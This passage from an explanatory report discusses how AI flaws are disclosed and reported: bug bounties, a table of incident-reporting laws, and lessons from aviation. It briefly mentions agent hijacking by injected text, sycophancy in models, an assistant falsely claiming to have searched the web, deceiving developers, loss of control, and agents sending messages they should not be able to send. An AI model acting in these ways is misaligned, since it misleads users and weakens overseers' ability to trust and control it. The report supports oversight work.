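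Computer security researchers already have such legal protection. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promises not to sue researchers for accidental violations and waives the terms of service that would prevent their work. In return, they must keep each finding confidential until OpenAI gives permission to release it, which it aims to do within 90 days. The policy covers security weaknesses, so it offers little protection to someone who sends a chatbot thousands of medical questions in two dialects to compare its answers.

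In March 2026, OpenAI introduced rewards for reports of some safety problems. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), a report of text that hijacks an agent qualifies only if the problem recurs at least half the time. This keeps staff from investigating chance results, but it also excludes rare failures. The government testers' attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time, so it would only just have met the requirement.

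A flaw may also affect several companies' models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that when the two companies tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic found some degree of sycophancy in both companies' models. A researcher who reports a shared flaw to only one developer leaves users of the other affected models at risk. A coordinator could inform all the developers at once and agree with them on a publication date. But a fixed period of secrecy, such as 90 days, suits AI flaws less well than software bugs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) points out that engineers can often patch a security weakness, whereas a fault in a model's behaviour may be harder to remove. If there is still no fix when the period ends, warning users may be more important than giving developers more time.

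### What the law requires

A developer can refuse an auditor or ignore a researcher, but in some places it must report serious incidents to the government.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What becomes public | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | No duty to publish reports | In force since August 2025 |
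| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | The same kinds of serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread cases or disrupted infrastructure | No duty to publish reports | Postponed with other high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency office | A catastrophe; theft of a model or loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Anonymous annual summaries from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
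| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, to the state | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No duty to publish reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for audits, which can reveal failures that the developer has not noticed, whereas a duty to report an incident begins only when somebody knows about it. Outside the European Union and the United States, Wei and Heim list reporting rules in China and South Korea. China's 2023 rules require companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems.

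Mengesha and colleagues criticise the European definition of a serious incident for leaving out many harms that most people would call serious. They also note that European reports go to separate authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. One developer could therefore report a failure that also affects other developers' models without those developers or the public learning of it.

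Many of the failures that users can't see don't meet any of the reporting triggers in the table. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to people who write in a dialect, there is usually no event to report, though European regulators might act if someone proved unlawful discrimination. An assistant that falsely reports having searched the web misleads its users but doesn't normally cause serious injury. A child's attachment to a chatbot may lead to a report in Europe if the child dies and the developer accepts that the two are probably connected, but not if the child loses sleep and friends. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that the Californian and New York laws don't cover emotional dependence and similar harms, while the EU's code partly covers them.

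Small losses can add up to a large one without triggering a report. If a chatbot's bad tax advice cost ten million people $150 each, the total would be $1.5 billion, which is above the $1 billion in damage that California's law requires for a catastrophe. But the law counts only damage from a single incident, and only from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control.

Clear definitions matter because companies exploit gaps in them. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data breach laws, some of which exempted stolen data that was encrypted. Companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Wei and Heim also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect reports to be used against them in court. Fewer records at AI developers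 would weaken the searches most likely to reveal quiet failures.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In the United States, the Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes so that people can learn from them before they cause an accident. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report their own errors and near misses. NASA has run the system since the 1970s on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. People have sent in more than two million reports, some with information the FAA got from no other source.

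Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than serious accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a regulator that required reports only of major harm would have missed more than 99% of them.

Mandatory reporting has different advantages. It can supply most of the reports a regulator receives. By one estimate, device manufacturers legally required to report supply 90% of the entries in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. Mandatory reporting can also discourage carelessness. After American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average.

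Wei and Heim conclude that a single system can rarely both collect voluntary reports and hold companies responsible for harm. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, and an agency can't hold a company responsible for a death if it has promised not to punish anyone. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, with mandatory reports for serious harm and voluntary ones for near misses and suspected flaws.

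Publishing incident reports would warn users and other developers about dangers, but people report more freely when they expect protection. In a survey of doctors, 72% said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not obtain the report. Aviation gets some of both benefits by publishing what was learned and leaving out names. This would be harder for AI because there are so few leading developers that an unusual incident could be enough to identify the company.

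Voluntary participation may not transfer to AI either. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, since these companies compete fiercely and already withhold technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on trade unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

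A reporting system for AI would also need to reach several kinds of people. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to technicians. An equivalent for AI might have separate channels for developers' staff, outside testers, companies that deploy models, and users.

These channels work best for events that somebody can see. Bird strikes are hard to miss, and Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's systems. The closest equivalent in an AI company is an engineer seeing agents exchange messages they should not be able to send. A confidential channel might have brought OpenAI's scattered warnings of May and June 2026 to someone who could connect them.
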